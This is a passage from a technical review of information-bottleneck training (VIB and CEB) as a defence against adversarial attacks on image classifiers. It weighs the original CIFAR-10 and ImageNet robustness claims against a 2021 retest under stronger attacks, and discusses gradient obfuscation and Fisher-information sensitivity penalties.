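Fischer and Alemi used a very simple version of CEB. The network computes a list of numbers f(x) just before its final layer, and training adds independent standard normal noise η to each of them:

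z = f(x) + η

In VIB the encoder learns how much noise to use, but here the standard deviation is always 1. Each class y has a learned mean μ_y, and q(z|y) is a Gaussian around that mean with the same unit noise. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their centres, so the average loss for one image is

E[−log q(y|z)] + ½ e^(−ρ) ‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

The first term is cross-entropy on the noisy code, and the second pulls all images of a class towards one point. The factor e^(−ρ) is 0.007 at ρ = 5 and 0.37 at ρ = 1.

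At test time, no noise is added and the decoder receives f(x) itself. The classifier is therefore deterministic and has the same form as an ordinary network. This rules out randomness as a cause of gradient obfuscation, and an attacker doesn't need to average gradients over random draws.

The penalty doesn't rule out vanishing gradients, because it restricts the spread within a class but not the distance between classes. Moving the means apart reduces the effect of the unit noise and lowers the cross-entropy. The variant that Fischer and Alemi call the consistent classifier, for example, applies Bayes' rule to the class distributions and, for equally common classes, picks the nearest mean. If two means are 10 units apart, an image whose code sits on one of them gets a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰ for the other class. In single precision, that is small enough for the cross-entropy gradient to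 round to zero, which is the failure of PGD that Croce and Hein identified. High robust accuracy under PGD could therefore be a side effect of well-separated classes.

### CIFAR-10 under PGD

Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10, with ρ from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Every network was a Wide ResNet 28×10, which has 28 layers and ten times the standard width. They trained each one for 1,500 passes over the data with AutoAugment, which transforms the training images to make them more varied.

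Only the 17 networks with ρ of 1 or more learned. The other eight ended up guessing, even though Fischer and Alemi started every run with almost no penalty and lowered ρ only after training had begun. They attribute the failures to the networks' limited capacity and report that larger networks can train at lower ρ. So the networks in this experiment could not be trained at ρ = 0, where the code should, in theory, contain no superfluous information.

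The attacks were 20-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a comparable L2 attack. Fischer and Alemi chose the settings so that both attacks would be about equally hard for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Mądry supplied the results for that network.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under L∞ PGD | Under L2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | similar to L2 | 45.7% |
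| Deterministic, no batch normalisation | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
| CEB, no batch normalisation | 93.9–95.1% | many above the adversarially trained network | over 80% |
| Deterministic, batch normalisation | 97.3% | 0% | 73% |
| CEB, batch normalisation | not given | rarely above 10% | not given |

Robustness rose as ρ fell. When Fischer and Alemi varied the attack budget ε, every CEB network they plotted with ρ of 4 or less beat the adversarially trained network at most budgets. If these figures are right, a change to the loss that takes little compute outperforms adversarial training against the type of attack used in that training, and gives about seven points more clean accuracy.

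The L2 column is a reason to doubt these results. An undefended network kept 66% accuracy under an attack that left the adversarially trained network with 45.7%. Fischer and Alemi conclude that adversarial training failed to carry over from L∞ to L2. That may be part of the explanation, but the attack may also have worked badly on the networks without adversarial training. If so, a defence tested with the same attack could look strong because the attack was weak.

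The attack's settings make this plausible. Each step was 4/3 of the budget divided by the number of steps, or about 0.53 brightness levels for a budget of 8 levels and 20 steps. A pixel starting at its original value needs a net 15 steps in one direction to reach the edge of the budget, so it can't get there if more than two steps go the other way first. This matters little on a smooth loss surface, but on a jagged one it leaves much of the budget unused. Fischer and Alemi give the norm, budget, number of steps and step size for their attacks, but do not list restarts.

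Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over a batch of images, is another complication. Fischer and Alemi removed it from the main experiment because every small CIFAR-10 network they had trained with it did much worse under L∞ attack. The CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy, the level of guessing. A lower ρ still helped, but most of the L∞ robustness appeared only when they combined the penalty with removing batch normalisation, which has no role in the bottleneck argument.

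Batch normalisation may make networks truly easier to attack, or removing it may let the internal signals grow until the gradients vanish. Either would produce the pattern in the table. The claim that CEB does not reduce accuracy holds against the 94.4% baseline without batch normalisation, but the deterministic network with batch normalisation reached 97.3%, two to three points above the CEB networks.

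Fischer checked for gradient obfuscation in a related experiment on a deeper network, Wide ResNet 62×7, which trained successfully at ρ = 0 and reached 97.51% clean accuracy. Under seven-step PGD, it beat the adversarially trained network at all budgets except L∞ values between 2 and 7 levels. He then tested the ρ = 0 network on adversarial images built on two other networks, a CEB network with ρ = 5 and the adversarially trained one. These transfer attacks reduced its accuracy less than direct attacks did, which he took as evidence that its gradients were not misleading.

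The transfer attack would have exposed a problem if it had beaten the direct attack, but its doing worse proves little, because images built on one network often fail to fool another. One of the two source networks was also a CEB model, so its gradients might have had the same defect. In 2021 Korshunova and colleagues retested the CIFAR-10 result under stronger attacks.

### Common corruptions

For ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks from scratch: 6 with ordinary cross-entropy, 60 with CEB, and 20 with CEB and the consistent classifier. They used ResNet50 and the deeper ResNet152, each without AutoAugment, with AutoAugment, and with AutoAugment at double width. For each CEB version they tried every whole-number ρ from 1 to 10 and reported the network with the best clean accuracy. Because each baseline was a single network, this selection slightly favours CEB on clean images. They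 did not select for robustness, so CEB was not tuned to the other tests.

In the table, the number before each arrow is for ordinary training and the number after it is for CEB with a standard linear decoder. Lower corruption error is better, and the other columns are accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Clean | Corruption error | ImageNet-A | L∞ PGD | L2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no AutoAugment | 76.0 → 77.2 | 77.0 → 72.0 | 3.2 → 5.1 | 0.5 → 9.0 | 0.3 → 19.8 |
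| ResNet50 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 64.4 → 62.1 | 5.8 → 8.0 | 0.6 → 2.7 | 0.3 → 10.3 |
| ResNet50, double width | 78.2 → 79.8 | 62.0 → 57.8 | 10.2 → 11.9 | 0.6 → 6.8 | 0.2 → 15.5 |
| ResNet152, no AutoAugment | 77.6 → 78.4 | 71.9 → 65.7 | 6.6 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 16.2 | 0.6 → 29.1 |
| ResNet152 | 79.3 → 80.1 | 57.4 → 55.0 | 12.9 → 13.5 | 0.6 → 16.2 | 0.8 → 30.9 |
| ResNet152, double width | 79.3 → 80.7 | 57.8 → 53.2 | 15.4 → 18.0 | 0.7 → 20.7 | 0.9 → 32.0 |

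The corruption test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the test images at five strengths each. For each kind, a network's total error over the five strengths is divided by that of AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of these 15 ratios as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

CEB lowered this error for all six networks, by 2.3 to 6.2 points. It also lowered the raw error on every corruption, except that the error on contrast rose by 0.1 points for the normal-width ResNet152 with AutoAugment. Better clean accuracy explains only part of the gain, since the average error on corrupted images fell by two to six times as many points as the error on clean ones. AutoAugment had a larger effect, taking the ordinary ResNet50 from 77.0 to 64.4, and adding CEB reduced that further.

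The corruption results are the most trustworthy robustness results in the paper. The test doesn't use the network's gradients to choose the corruptions, so misleading gradients can't inflate the score. Like other random tests, though, it is a poor predictor of robustness to deliberate attacks.

Fischer and Alemi also compared two CIFAR-10 networks on that dataset's corruption test. The one trained at ρ = 0 had a mean corruption error of 52.0, against 61.2 at ρ = 5, a reduction of 15%. They caution that AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 settings change brightness and contrast, so the networks were in effect trained on two of the test's corruptions. The scores are therefore not comparable with other published ones, though both networks had the same advantage. Fischer and Alemi don't explain how they had a ρ = 0 network when none of the 28×10 networks had trained at that value. The pair may be the 62×7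 networks from Fischer's experiment, which used the same two values.

### Natural adversarial examples and targeted attacks

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers, for instance because an object appears with a texture that usually belongs to something else. CEB improved every network's accuracy on them by between 0.6 and 2.6 points. These gains are small, and even the best network, a double-width ResNet152 with the consistent classifier, classified only 18.2% of the photographs correctly.

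The PGD columns show far larger gains. The attacker picked a random wrong class for each image and took ten steps to try to make the network predict it, with an L∞ budget of 16 brightness levels or an L2 budget chosen to make the attack about as hard for the ordinary ResNet50. Ordinary networks scored below 1% accuracy, while the double-width ResNet152 with CEB scored 20.7% under the L∞ attack and 32.0% under the L2 attack.

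Lower corruption error did not bring higher accuracy under the L∞ attack. For ResNet50 with CEB, AutoAugment cut the corruption error from 72.0 to 62.1 but also cut accuracy under the attack from 9.0% to 2.7%. The ordinary networks' corruption errors ranged from 77.0 to 57.4, yet their accuracy under attack was almost the same.

Some of the PGD gains seem to have depended on a short attack. In the February 2020 preprint, Fischer and Alemi used the same L∞ budget and step size but took 20 steps, and all the ResNet50 networks except those with the consistent classifier scored below 1%. In the final version, which used ten steps, the ResNet50 networks with the linear decoder scored 9.0%, 2.7% and 6.8%. The two versions also differ in their corruption scores, so the number of steps may not be the only change. The ResNet152 results changed less, with a CEB network without AutoAugment scoring 17.09%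 in the preprint, close to the 16.2% in the final version. Twenty steps is still a modest attack, and a random-target attack is easier to resist than one that succeeds with any wrong answer.

In *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025) tested CEB on ImageNet with less compute. They trained CEB, VIB and deterministic classifiers on top of the same frozen network, five times per setting. CEB again resisted attacks better than the deterministic classifier, but bottleneck training mostly lowered clean accuracy, whereas Fischer and Alemi had seen it rise when they trained whole networks. The attacks were one-step FGSM and the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, the same two that Alemi and colleagues had used in 2016. Weingarten and colleagues left PGD and AutoAttack to future work.

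## The 2021 retest under stronger attacks

Korshunova and colleagues trained new VIB and CEB networks and attacked them harder than the earlier studies had. Korshunova and David Stutz did the work as interns at DeepMind, and the five authors presented it as a poster at a 2021 workshop on adversarial machine learning. Alemi, who had co-written both earlier studies with Fischer, was one of the five, so the criticism did not come from a rival group. Fischer was not an author.

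They complained that earlier work on bottleneck models had not looked into gradient obfuscation. That isn't quite right, since Fischer had run transfer attacks to check for it, in a paper they don't cite. But his check could not have ruled out obfuscation.

### MNIST: the grey image

The digit experiments used code based on the original VIB code, with the same layer sizes, 256-number representation and training schedule. They used ten trained networks for each β, whereas Alemi and colleagues had attacked three. Images and attack budgets are given on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which the network converts internally to −1 to 1. The earlier paper had left the scale unclear for its attacks. Every network correctly classified between 98.2% and 98.9% of the unmodified digits.

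The VIB networks again did much better than the deterministic ones under FGSM with budgets of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, so the original result did not depend on one implementation or a few lucky seeds. But the best β was 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the mean mode, which sets the noise to zero, no longer matched the accuracy of averaging over 12 codes. Noise at test time therefore had some effect in the retest, and the paper does not explain why.

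The first check is the result at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey and so reduce accuracy to the 10% that guessing achieves. The VIB networks scored above 10% under FGSM, so that score overstates their robust accuracy at this budget. Testing their robustness at smaller budgets required an attack with more steps.

### MNIST: restarts

The 2021 retest used PGD to attack the VIB networks with β = 0.01, taking 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.2. The steps total 0.4, the full width of the allowed range, so the attack could reach any permitted change from any starting point. As the number of random starts increased, accuracy fell to zero.

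Restarting an attack can reveal weaknesses that a single run misses. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of fooling the network on any image. One run then leaves an accuracy of 70%, which looks like a strong defence, but ten runs leave about 3%, and twenty leave less than 0.1%. Real images differ in how hard they are to attack, so the decline is usually less regular, but a fall to zero means that every image had an adversarial example within the budget. Accuracy doesn't have to fall to zero at this budget. Croce and Hein's strongest attack left an adversarially trained MNIST network with 88.56% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.3.

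At ε = 0.1, the VIB networks became less robust than the deterministic baseline when the attack used enough restarts. This appendix result may be the most damaging one for VIB on MNIST, because the bottleneck networks did worse than an undefended network, whereas a score of zero can at worst tie with one. It covers only β = 0.01, which had been the best setting under FGSM.

Restarts could make VIB look less robust than it is, because its classifier is noisy. If the network averages over 12 random codes, each restart also brings new noise, and an attacker who tries often enough may succeed once through an unusual draw. Alemi and colleagues introduced the averaging partly to prevent this. Noise probably doesn't explain accuracy falling to zero, since the same noise leaves accuracy on clean digits above 98%. Retesting each successful image with new noise would remove the doubt.

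The retest did not include the Carlini-Wagner attack, so VIB's odd resistance to that attack at β = 0, where the loss has no compression penalty, remains unexplained.

### CIFAR-10: an undefended network that looked robust

For the colour photographs, the encoder was a pre-activation ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, followed by the same small network as in the MNIST experiments. Each model trained for 1,000 passes over the data, with only random crops and flips to vary the images. For CEB, ρ started at 100, which is almost no penalty, and fell to its target during the first four passes. Each setting had ten seeds, and runs that ended up guessing, most of them at ρ = 1, were dropped. The remaining networks had a clean accuracy above 90%.

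The first attack was 20-step PGD from a single random start, with the settings of Mądry and colleagues. Some of the deterministic networks, which had no defence, scored higher than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained ResNet. The test is therefore not a valid way to compare ordinary and adversarial training, since it would rank ordinary training as the better defence. Fischer and Alemi had relied on a similar 20-step attack when they reported that CEB beat adversarial training.

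Short steps cannot be the cause here, because the 20 steps of 0.007 add up to about 4.5 times the budget of 8/255, whereas Fischer and Alemi's steps added up to only 1.33 times theirs. Overconfidence is a likelier cause. The deterministic networks were trained without regularisation and reportedly overfit, so after 1,000 passes they may be confident enough for the cross-entropy gradient to vanish. The retest did not isolate this cause, but the accuracy of the same networks under better attacks is consistent with it.

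Repeating PGD with more restarts also substantially lowered the accuracy of the CEB networks with ρ = 3. The MNIST pattern was therefore not limited to VIB, small greyscale images or encoders that learn their own noise level.

### The stronger attack sequence

To get closer to the true robust accuracy, the authors combined two parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that Gowal, another of the five, had published with colleagues in 2019. They ran the attacks in this order:

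| Attack | Loss it tries to raise | Restarts | Steps per restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | cross-entropy | 5 | 100 |
| APGD | difference of logits ratio | 5 | 100 |
| MultiTargeted | margin | 10 | 200 |

An image that survived the whole sequence had withstood at least 3,000 gradient steps, compared with 20 in the first test.

The change of loss probably matters as much as the number of steps. Let s_y be the network's score for the correct class before the scores become probabilities, and s_t the score for a wrong class t. The margin loss is s_t − s_y. Its gradient doesn't vanish when the probability of the correct class approaches 1, because the loss never converts the scores into probabilities. MultiTargeted aims at different wrong classes in turn. The difference of logits ratio is the scale-free loss that Croce and Hein introduced:

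DLR = −(s_y − s_m) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

Here s_m is the highest score among the wrong classes, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the fraction.

The deterministic networks fell to zero accuracy, including those that had appeared to beat adversarial training. Some CEB networks stayed above zero, but their accuracy varied widely between seeds. The best, trained with ρ = 2, kept 15.8%.

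For comparison, a network that gives every image the same label has a robust accuracy of 10% on ten equally common classes, because no attack can change its answer. The runs that ended up guessing therefore had to be excluded, since they could have raised the bottleneck average above that of the deterministic networks without recognising anything. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. The best CEB network, picked from ten seeds at each of several values of ρ, reached little more than a third of that.

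The authors mention two possible explanations for the variation between seeds. Bottleneck networks are hard to train, so some runs may reach a more robust solution than others, depending on where they start. Alternatively, the networks may be about equally weak, but the attack may fail on some of them because their gradients are unreliable. In that case, the 15.8% reflects the attack's failures, and the true figure could be close to zero.

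A gradient-free attack could have helped to separate the two, but the sequence doesn't include one. It leaves out Square Attack and FAB, the other two parts of AutoAttack. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) compared gradient-free attacks with white-box ones on several CIFAR-10 defences. The gradient-free attacks were stronger against two of them, which the paper took as evidence of misleading gradients. The retest gave good reason to suspect misleading gradients in CEB networks too, so the missing check is a real gap. Adding a gradient-free attack to the sequence could lower the 15.8% but not raise it.

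### Flat loss surfaces

The authors then plotted the cross-entropy loss around photographs of a truck, an airplane, a frog and a deer, using the CEB network that had scored 15.8%. For each image they chose two directions, one towards the worst adversarial example that PGD had found and one towards the worst found in a random direction. They moved the image step by step along both and recorded the loss at every point.

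The CEB network produced large flat areas in these plots, where adversarially trained networks typically produce a smooth slope. Elsewhere, the paper describes the loss surfaces of bottleneck models as highly non-smooth, which is compatible with the flat areas if the surface consists of plateaus with steep edges.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full step even where the gradient is small. It can still fail on a plateau. If the gradient for a pixel rounds to exactly zero, its sign is zero and the pixel doesn't move. If the gradient is tiny but not zero, PGD may follow a slight local ripple that leads nowhere near the edge. The adversarial examples lie beyond the edge, and the gradient in the middle of the plateau doesn't show which way to go. A different random start may lie closer to the edge, which would explain why restarts kept finding new failures.

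CEB's loss permits such a surface because it draws each class together without limiting the distance between classes. The penalty meant to discard superfluous information may therefore also have hidden the gradient. The plots can't establish that compression caused the flatness, because there are no matching plots for the deterministic networks, which had also resisted weak PGD. The plots also show only two-dimensional slices through a space of 3,072 pixel values, for four images and one network.

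Korshunova and colleagues also point out that neither bottleneck loss penalises a network for misclassifying images near a training image, so training can put the boundary between two classes at any distance from that image. They suggest that CEB networks might be robust to perturbations much smaller than 8/255. In a toy problem with two features, a simple VIB classifier failed to ignore the fragile one, which gave them another reason to doubt that compression puts the boundary in a safe place.

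### What the authors concluded

Their abstract states that "information bottlenecks alone are not a strong defense strategy" and that obfuscation likely influenced the earlier results. In the body of the paper they are firmer, calling obfuscation the main reason for the apparent robustness and saying that the robustness of bottleneck models was previously overestimated.

The 2021 experiments were "inconclusive as to whether IB models offer adversarial robustness gains" over the undefended deterministic baseline. On MNIST, the promising results under FGSM did not hold under PGD with restarts. On CIFAR-10, some CEB networks did significantly better than the baseline under the strongest attack, but results varied between seeds and the researchers could not find the cause.

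The bottleneck networks in the retest were far less robust than adversarially trained ones, but it is unclear whether they were more robust than networks with no defence. Every deterministic network scored zero, so sampling error can't explain the surviving 15.8%. Either some CEB networks are slightly more robust or the attack was still too weak.

The 2021 paper compares this with a disagreement over the β-VAE, a related model that learns to reconstruct images from a compressed code. One group had found that a larger β made the model harder to attack, and another had challenged that claim using different measures. The paper recommends basic obfuscation checks in any future study of bottleneck robustness. It also suggests looking for conditions under which CEB reliably reaches its more robust solutions, and combining bottlenecks with adversarial training or with a penalty on the curvature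 of the loss.

### Whether the result carries over to the original networks

The retest did not attack any of the networks behind the original claims. On MNIST, the new ones were close copies. On CIFAR-10 they differed in almost every respect:

| | Fischer and Alemi | Korshunova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet 28×10 | pre-activation ResNet-18 with a small network on top |
| Batch normalisation | removed for the main results | not mentioned |
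| Changes to training images | AutoAugment | random crops and flips |
| Passes over the data | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Networks per value of ρ | 1 | 10 |
| Undefended network under 20-step L∞ PGD | 8% | above 45.8% for some seeds |

Batch normalisation matters most here, because Fischer and Alemi obtained their high L∞ scores only after removing it. ResNet-18 normally includes it. If the retest kept it, low scores for CEB would be roughly as expected from the original results and would provide little evidence about networks without it. Korshunova and colleagues describe the optimiser, learning rates and starting weights but do not mention batch normalisation, so it is unclear from the paper whether they kept it.

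However, the last row of the table shows that Fischer and Alemi's undefended networks did badly under L∞ PGD with or without batch normalisation, while some of the undefended networks in the retest did well under an attack with the same number of steps. This suggests that some other difference, perhaps the lack of regularisation, had flattened the loss of the retest networks. The retest therefore shows that weak PGD can fail completely on an undefended network, but not that it failed to the same extent on the Wide ResNets, because a similar attack broke their undefended versions under the L∞ limit.

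Network size may also matter for CEB, since larger networks can train at the lower values of ρ that Fischer and Alemi associated with more robustness. The smaller networks in the retest often failed to train at ρ = 1. A Wide ResNet might therefore do better than 15.8% under the same attack sequence.

Still, the original CIFAR-10 figures are hard to accept as they stand. In Fischer and Alemi's own L2 test, an undefended network also beat the adversarially trained one, a warning sign much like the one in the retest. They trained only one network per value of ρ, so they could not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the seed at any single value. A CEB network that keeps most of its robust accuracy under AutoAttack would resolve these doubts, but neither earlier study includes one.

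The retest also contains no L2 attack and no ImageNet experiment, so the ImageNet PGD scores still need the same checks. The criticism does not apply to the gains on corrupted images, which don't depend on gradients.

There appears to be no published attack on the original Wide ResNets since 2021, and no published reply from Fischer, though Alemi co-wrote the retest. In 2025, Weingarten and colleagues still described Fischer and Alemi's experiments as further substantiating CEB's gains, citing among other things the targeted PGD results on ImageNet. Some later bottleneck papers include obfuscation checks. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) compares one-step with multi-step attacks and includes a test with an unlimited budget. *InfoAT* (2022), which combines a bottleneck with adversarial training, includes two attacks that need no gradients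 from the network.

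## Why compression alone does not ensure robustness

The 2021 retest left open whether better training could make bottleneck networks robust. Part of that question can be answered without running an attack, because the bottleneck objective does not depend on the distance between inputs.

### Two codes with the same score

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of two numbers, x1 = 10y and x2 = 0.01y. One encoder outputs the sign of x1 and another outputs the sign of x2. Both outputs always equal y, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) = 1 bit for each encoder, and both score 1 − β for every β.

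An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.1 can change x2 from 0.01 to −0.09 and flip the second code. Flipping the first code takes a change of more than 10. More data would not help to choose between the two codes, because they differ only on inputs such as (10, −0.09), which never appear unless an attacker creates them.

The tie reflects a general property of mutual information, which doesn't change when an invertible function transforms X. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) uses this fact in one of its proofs. Multiplying x2 by 1,000 makes it as hard to flip as x1 but leaves every term in the objective unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't depend on the units of the input, even though a perturbation budget is stated in those units.

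Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, argue that compression alone does not make a neural network robust. In one of their examples, the first class has x1 between 0 and 0.5 and x2 close to 0, while the second has x1 close to 0 and x2 between 0.5 and 1. A network that outputs x1 + x2 has to put its boundary at about 0.5, where the classes meet, while a network that outputs x2 alone can put it at 0.25, in the middle of the gap between them. Both networks have the same bottleneck score, but only the first misclassifies a slightly noisy member of the second class at (0, 0.45).

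One possible remedy is to apply the objective to the final decision instead of the code, but this does not restore robustness. Adding noise to the code can help, because codes that lie close together become hard to tell apart. But the encoder can amplify a fragile feature before the noise is added. In the example with x1 = 10y and x2 = 0.01y, the codes x1 + η and 1000·x2 + η have the same distribution, so the VIB loss is the same for both. Gradient descent from small weights would probably favour x1, since it needs a much smaller weight, but that would be a side effect of the training procedure.

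Amjad and Geiger conclude that the reported successes of bottleneck training come from changes such as added noise and replacement losses, not from the bottleneck principle itself. They suggest it may be better to design penalties that directly enforce properties such as robustness.

### A toy problem with a robust optimum

Korshunova and colleagues built a two-feature problem in which the ideal bottleneck code happens to be the robust one. The label is again +1 or −1. The first feature, x1, is uniform between 0 and 10 when the label is +1 and between −10 and 0 when it is −1, so its sign always gives the label. The second, x2, lies between −1 and 1. Its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time and so carries 0.53 bits of information about it. With β = 0.1, three simple codes score as follows.

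| The code keeps | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign of x1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| sign of x2 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.43 |
| both signs | 1 | 1.47 | 0.85 |

No code can do better than the sign of x1. The label has only 1 bit of entropy, and a code always holds at least as much information about the input as about the label, so the objective can't exceed 1 − β.

The VIB classifier they trained did not learn this code. It also used x2, so an attack could fool it by adding 1 to x2 or subtracting 1 from it, depending on the label. Too little data can't be the reason, since each of the 1,000 training updates used 1,024 fresh examples. The attacked inputs were not especially strange either. Shifting x2 by 1 moves a typical example into the region where x2 has the wrong sign, which also contains a tenth of the ordinary data.

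The paper lists several possible causes: gradient descent, the approximate loss, the competition between the loss's two terms, or something not yet understood. Noise in the code may also contribute. When x1 is close to 0, a noisy code may not show the sign of x1 clearly, in which case x2 adds evidence about the label. This does not happen at the exact optimum, where the code gives the sign of x1 without error.

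Here the objective has a robust optimum, but training fails to reach it. A better optimiser or a tighter bound might fix this. Neither would help in the example with 10y and 0.01y, where even perfect training could return the fragile code.

Better optimisation could even reduce robustness. Suppose x1 = ±10 agrees with the label only 90% of the time, while x2 = ±0.01 always agrees. At β = 0.1, the sign of x2 scores 0.90 and the sign of x1 scores 0.43, so the best code is the sign of x2, which a change of 0.1 can flip.

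A second toy problem in the retest, borrowed from earlier work on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, gives a similar result. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the sign of the label y 95% of the time. Another 100 features are normally distributed around 0.3y with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can give all 100 means the wrong sign but can't flip the first feature. Korshunova and colleagues write that one might expect the compression penalty to push a bottleneck model towards the first feature.

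The exact objective gives the opposite ranking. The average of the 100 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time and carries 0.985 bits about the label, compared with 0.714 bits for the sign of the strong feature. Both codes use 1 bit, so the fragile code, based on the weak features, scores higher for every β.

The trained VIB model was still more robust than a linear classifier on this problem, but only when it sampled its code at random during the test. If it had learned to rely on the strong feature, it should have kept that advantage without this randomness.

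### Penalising sensitivity to the input

A kernel-based substitute for the compression penalty comes with a theorem about sensitivity, but a more direct repair is to add a term that measures sensitivity itself. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, use Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how quickly a distribution changes with its parameters. They treat the input x as the parameter and the code as the random outcome:

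Φ(x) = E[ ‖∇ₓ log p(z|x)‖² ]

The average is over codes z drawn for that input, and Φ(Z|X) is the further average over inputs. The extended objective is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − λ Φ(Z|X)

where λ is the weight of the new penalty (the paper calls it β and uses γ for compression). The authors also study a version that replaces I(Z;Y) with the squared error in predicting Y and drops the compression term.

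To see what the penalty controls, let δ be a small change to the input. Expand log p(z|x + δ) to second order in δ and average over z. The first-order term vanishes because probabilities sum to 1 for every input, and what remains is

KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀ F(x) δ

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, the average of s sᵀ with s = ∇ₓ log p(z|x), and Φ(x) is the sum of its diagonal entries. F(x) has no negative eigenvalues, so none of them can exceed that sum. For small changes, therefore, the KL divergence is at most about

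½ ‖δ‖² Φ(x)

If Φ(x) is small, a small change to the input in any direction leaves the distribution of codes almost the same. Pensia and colleagues use the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, which makes no difference at second order. They state the result as an equality for all directions, but their proof supports only the upper bound, which is the part that matters for robustness.

For a Gaussian encoder with fixed noise, z = μ(x) + σ·η, the penalty takes a familiar form. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each coordinate of μ with respect to each input number. The gradient of the log-probability is then J(x)ᵀη/σ. Averaging its squared length over the noise gives

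Φ(x) = ‖J(x)‖² / σ²

where ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the encoder is linear and σ = 1, this is just the sum of its squared weights, the usual L2 penalty on weights.

The new term distinguishes the codes x1 + η and 1000·x2 + η, which have the same mutual information with the input and the label. With unit noise, their Fisher information is 1 and 1,000,000, respectively. Rescaling the code together with its noise doesn't change Φ, so the encoder can't reduce the penalty just by changing the code's units. Rescaling the input does change Φ, as it should if the attacker's budget stays the same.

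Pensia and colleagues also prove that an upper limit on Φ(Z|X) implies an upper limit on I(X;Z). Low sensitivity therefore forces some compression, so they can leave out the compression term. The reverse does not hold, since the two codes have equal information but very different sensitivity.

### The Gaussian solution and the experiments

When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the problem has an exact solution: the best code is also Gaussian and consists of linear projections of the input plus noise. The result is simplest for the squared-error version when all input coordinates are independent and have equal variance. Let cᵢ measure how strongly the input covaries with the target along direction i (formally, an eigenvalue of Σ_XY Σ_YX, where Σ_XY is the covariance between input and target). The best ratio of signal variance to noise variance in that direction is

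dᵢ = √(cᵢ/λ) − 1 if cᵢ ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise

A direction with cᵢ = 4λ has equal signal and noise in the code, and one with cᵢ below λ is dropped. As λ grows, the weakest directions drop out first. The ordinary bottleneck for Gaussian data has similar thresholds. If the target is a single number and the input has this simple covariance, both methods encode the same direction, so the penalty changes only how much noise the code contains.

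A synthetic classification problem shows the difference more clearly. Two classes are centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a variance of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.2 along the second. The most accurate linear classifier on clean data relies mainly on the second coordinate because it is less noisy. Its weights point about 84° from the first axis. It gets 99% of clean examples right, but only about 50% under attacks with an L2 budget of 1.1. A classifier that weights both coordinates equally, at 45°, gets 91% right on clean data and 62% under the same attacks.

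Strengthening the Fisher penalty turns the weights towards 45°, but it also makes the code noisier, and in the limit the code is pure noise. Pensia and colleagues found that accuracy at this budget first rose and then fell as they strengthened the penalty.

They also trained two small networks on MNIST, one with a single layer and one with several. Each network produced ten means and ten variances per image and averaged its prediction over 12 samples of the code, as Alemi and colleagues had done. They attacked both networks using FGSM with ε = 0.1 and ten random starting points per image. Without the penalty, the single-layer network was 14.31% accurate under attack and the deeper one 2.6%. Increasing λ improved accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy. For the deeper network, too large a λ reduced both.

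As in the original VIB paper, the improvements are given as ratios to low baselines, and even tripling an accuracy of 2.6% would leave the network below chance. PGD attacks on the deeper network gave lower accuracy but the same relative trend. The discussion reports that stronger attacks defeated the classifier but gives no figures. The experiments therefore support the claim that the penalty makes weak attacks less effective and does better than no penalty against PGD, but they do not show that it withstands strong attacks.

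### What a local average leaves out

Pensia and colleagues do prove a guarantee about decisions, but it is probabilistic. Let the margin be the gap between the probabilities of the classifier's two most likely labels. For a randomly chosen input, the prediction stays the same for every change of L2 length up to ε with probability at least

P(margin > √η) − (ε² Φ(Z|X) + o(ε²)) / η

Here η is any positive number, and o(ε²) is a remainder that becomes negligible relative to ε² as ε shrinks. The proof uses the KL bound to limit how much the margin can change, then limits how often a random input can exceed the average.

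The guarantee is weak with realistic numbers. FGSM at ε = 0.1 can change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, producing a perturbation with an L2 length of 2.8. If every image has a margin above 0.5, η can be 0.25. Guaranteeing that 90% of predictions stay the same under perturbations of this length would then require Φ(Z|X) to be below about 0.003, even if we ignored the remainder. There is little reason to ignore it at this length, since the approximation holds only for small changes.

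Φ(x) can also be far above its average for some images. If it is zero for 99% of images and 1,000 for the rest, its average is 10, the same as if it were 10 for every image. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose one with a value of 1,000.

A further difficulty would remain even if Φ(x) were tiny for every image in the data. Pensia and colleagues work out the penalty for a code with two values, +1 and −1, where the probability of +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−wx)):

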